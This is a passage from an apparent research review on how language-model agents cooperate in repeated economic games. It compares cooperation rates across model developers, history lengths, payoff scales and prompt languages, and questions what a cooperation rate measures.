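| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3%; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5%; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% | GPT-4.1: 53.7%; GPT-5.3: 23.0%; GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3%; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5%; Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 35.7% |

OpenAI's small models became less cooperative with each generation, while Google's became more cooperative. Among the larger models, however, GPT-5.4 cooperated twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro. Meta's models may also have become less cooperative. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 2 cooperated more than people do, whereas Llama 3 was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated.

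Reasoning made little difference to cooperation in Affonso's games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than its conventional V3. These results cast doubt on the idea that reasoning generally makes models selfish, especially the Claude and Gemini comparisons, which change only the reasoning.

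Affonso also claims that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. The table he cites gives only averages and ranges for each developer, which can't establish this. In a rough check using his 25 published cooperation rates, grouping the models by developer accounts for about 40% of the variance between them, but seven random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Separating the nine models he classes as frontier from the other sixteen accounts for 36%, compared with about 4% for a random split.

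That second figure also doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because the two sets of models had different opponents. The frontier models played only against fixed programs, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies its opponent's last move. The other sixteen models also played each other, and several of them almost always defected.

Differences in their opponents' moves seem to explain part of the gap in cooperation between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Opus cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 5% after a defection, while Haiku's rates were 69% and 5%. Haiku's opponents had cooperated in half of the previous rounds, compared with 72% for Opus. With the same mix of opponents' moves as Opus, Haiku would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%, which would close nearly half the gap. This adjustment is imperfect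 because opponents that copy a player's moves cooperate more when that player does.

An average cooperation rate can also hide what happens at the end of the game. Defecting in the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma always gives a higher payoff, because the opponent can't retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth, which were the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds, far above the 10 to 20% typical of people. Affonso suggests that Opus may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but accepts that the model may just not be applying this last-round reasoning. The percentages are imprecise, because he ran each frontier model only once against each opponent in each game.

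Newer models haven't settled the question, since even teams of Claude Opus 5.5 ran out of apples in the OpenSocialJax harvest game.

### When agents remember more

A language model can also become more capable by taking in longer prompts, which lets an agent see more of its history with a partner. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that seeing more history often makes agents cooperate less, although in theory it should help, since players need some memory to reward cooperation and punish defection.

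Liu and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, all from 2025 or earlier, in four games. Two or three agents running the same model played for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance after each round that the game would continue. The agents could see between zero and 80 past rounds. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The researchers class the other ten, where cooperation was at least 95%, as immune.

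Two of the models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, belong to the same family and differ mainly in size. In the Traveler's Dilemma, players name a price and each has a reason to undercut the other. The two models cooperated as follows:

| Game | 20B, 2 rounds visible | 120B, 2 rounds visible | 20B, 80 rounds visible | 120B, 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 92% | 100% | 21% | 100% |
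| Public goods game | 44% | 75% | 5% | 4% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 42% | 93% | 3% | 13% |

The larger model cooperated more in all three games when histories were short, but kept a large advantage only in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they were long. The effect of size therefore depends on both the game and the amount of history. Models also differed in which games they cooperated less in. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the public goods game with a long history, but only about 50% of the time in the Trust Game, even with two rounds visible.

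To test whether the history's length or its contents caused the decline, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the Trust Game with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested this way, even though the history was just as long. A long history therefore seems to reduce cooperation mainly because it includes old defections, which can provoke further retaliation.

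Asking the agents to explain their reasoning often made this worse. In one game, with 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when it gave only its decision, but 7% of the time when it reasoned first. Reasoning hurt this model less in the other games.

The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. Cooperation also rose in the three games it hadn't trained on. But 98% of the training examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to favour cooperation in general rather than to think ahead. The rise in games with different option names shows only that it hadn't just memorised which option to pick.

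The larger memory that reduced defection in the 2017 games held past experience for training the network, whereas a language model's history is part of what it reads before each move.

### What does a cooperation rate measure?

Three of these studies tested Llama-3.3-70B. It contributed more than any other model in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, and it cooperated in almost every round of Liu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma once it could see the previous round. But its cooperation rate across Affonso's cooperation games was 20%. Liu and colleagues told agents to maximise their long-term rewards and paired each agent with a copy of itself, while Affonso announced a fixed number of rounds and used a wide range of opponents. Researchers can't combine rates from separate studies into one ranking because the experiments differ so much.

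Even the units of the payoffs can change the result. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, used a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10. They multiplied all four penalties by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This changes the size of greed and fear but not their signs or their ratio, so a player that cares only about the penalties should behave the same at every scale. All five models changed their behaviour:

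| Model | Lowest cooperation rate across scales | Highest cooperation rate across scales |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok was either the least or the most cooperative of the five models, depending on the scale. The models' curves often moved in opposite directions, so averaging them made the effect look smaller than it was for most individual models.

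The researchers also wrote the prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The language in which agents cooperated most differed from model to model, and within each model the size of the scale effect varied by a factor of about two between languages. Language itself may not be the cause, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts gave slightly different instructions, listing penalties but telling the agents to maximise a reward.

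One line in each prompt told the agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. When every penalty was 1 or less, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. Han and colleagues don't know why. The prompt describes a police interrogation, so the models may have taken "cooperative" to mean willing to help the police. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative if the penalties were larger.

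Studies also use different thresholds for what counts as cooperation. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 100% for Claude and 99.7% for GPT-4o in a public goods game, but both contributed only about 10 of their 20 tokens on average. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted it as a failure to reach full cooperation when o3-mini agents settled at about 10 tokens in the earlier game.

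A high cooperation rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has weighed up the dilemma. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% when partners kept changing, which makes sense because a new partner can't return an earlier favour. However, a Qwen model cooperated in every round in both conditions, and a Phi model cooperated more when partners changed. Similarly, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studied a game where agents pay to protect their group from a possible loss. Most models paid roughly their fair share whatever the risk, even when there was none.

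Researchers can use a game without a dilemma as a baseline for interpreting cooperation rates. In the harmony game, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, so self-interested and generous agents should both always cooperate. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that Claude 3.5, Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated in this game only about 60% of the time on average. If the same models also cooperated 60% of the time in a Prisoner's Dilemma, that rate would not be evidence that they had resisted a temptation to defect.
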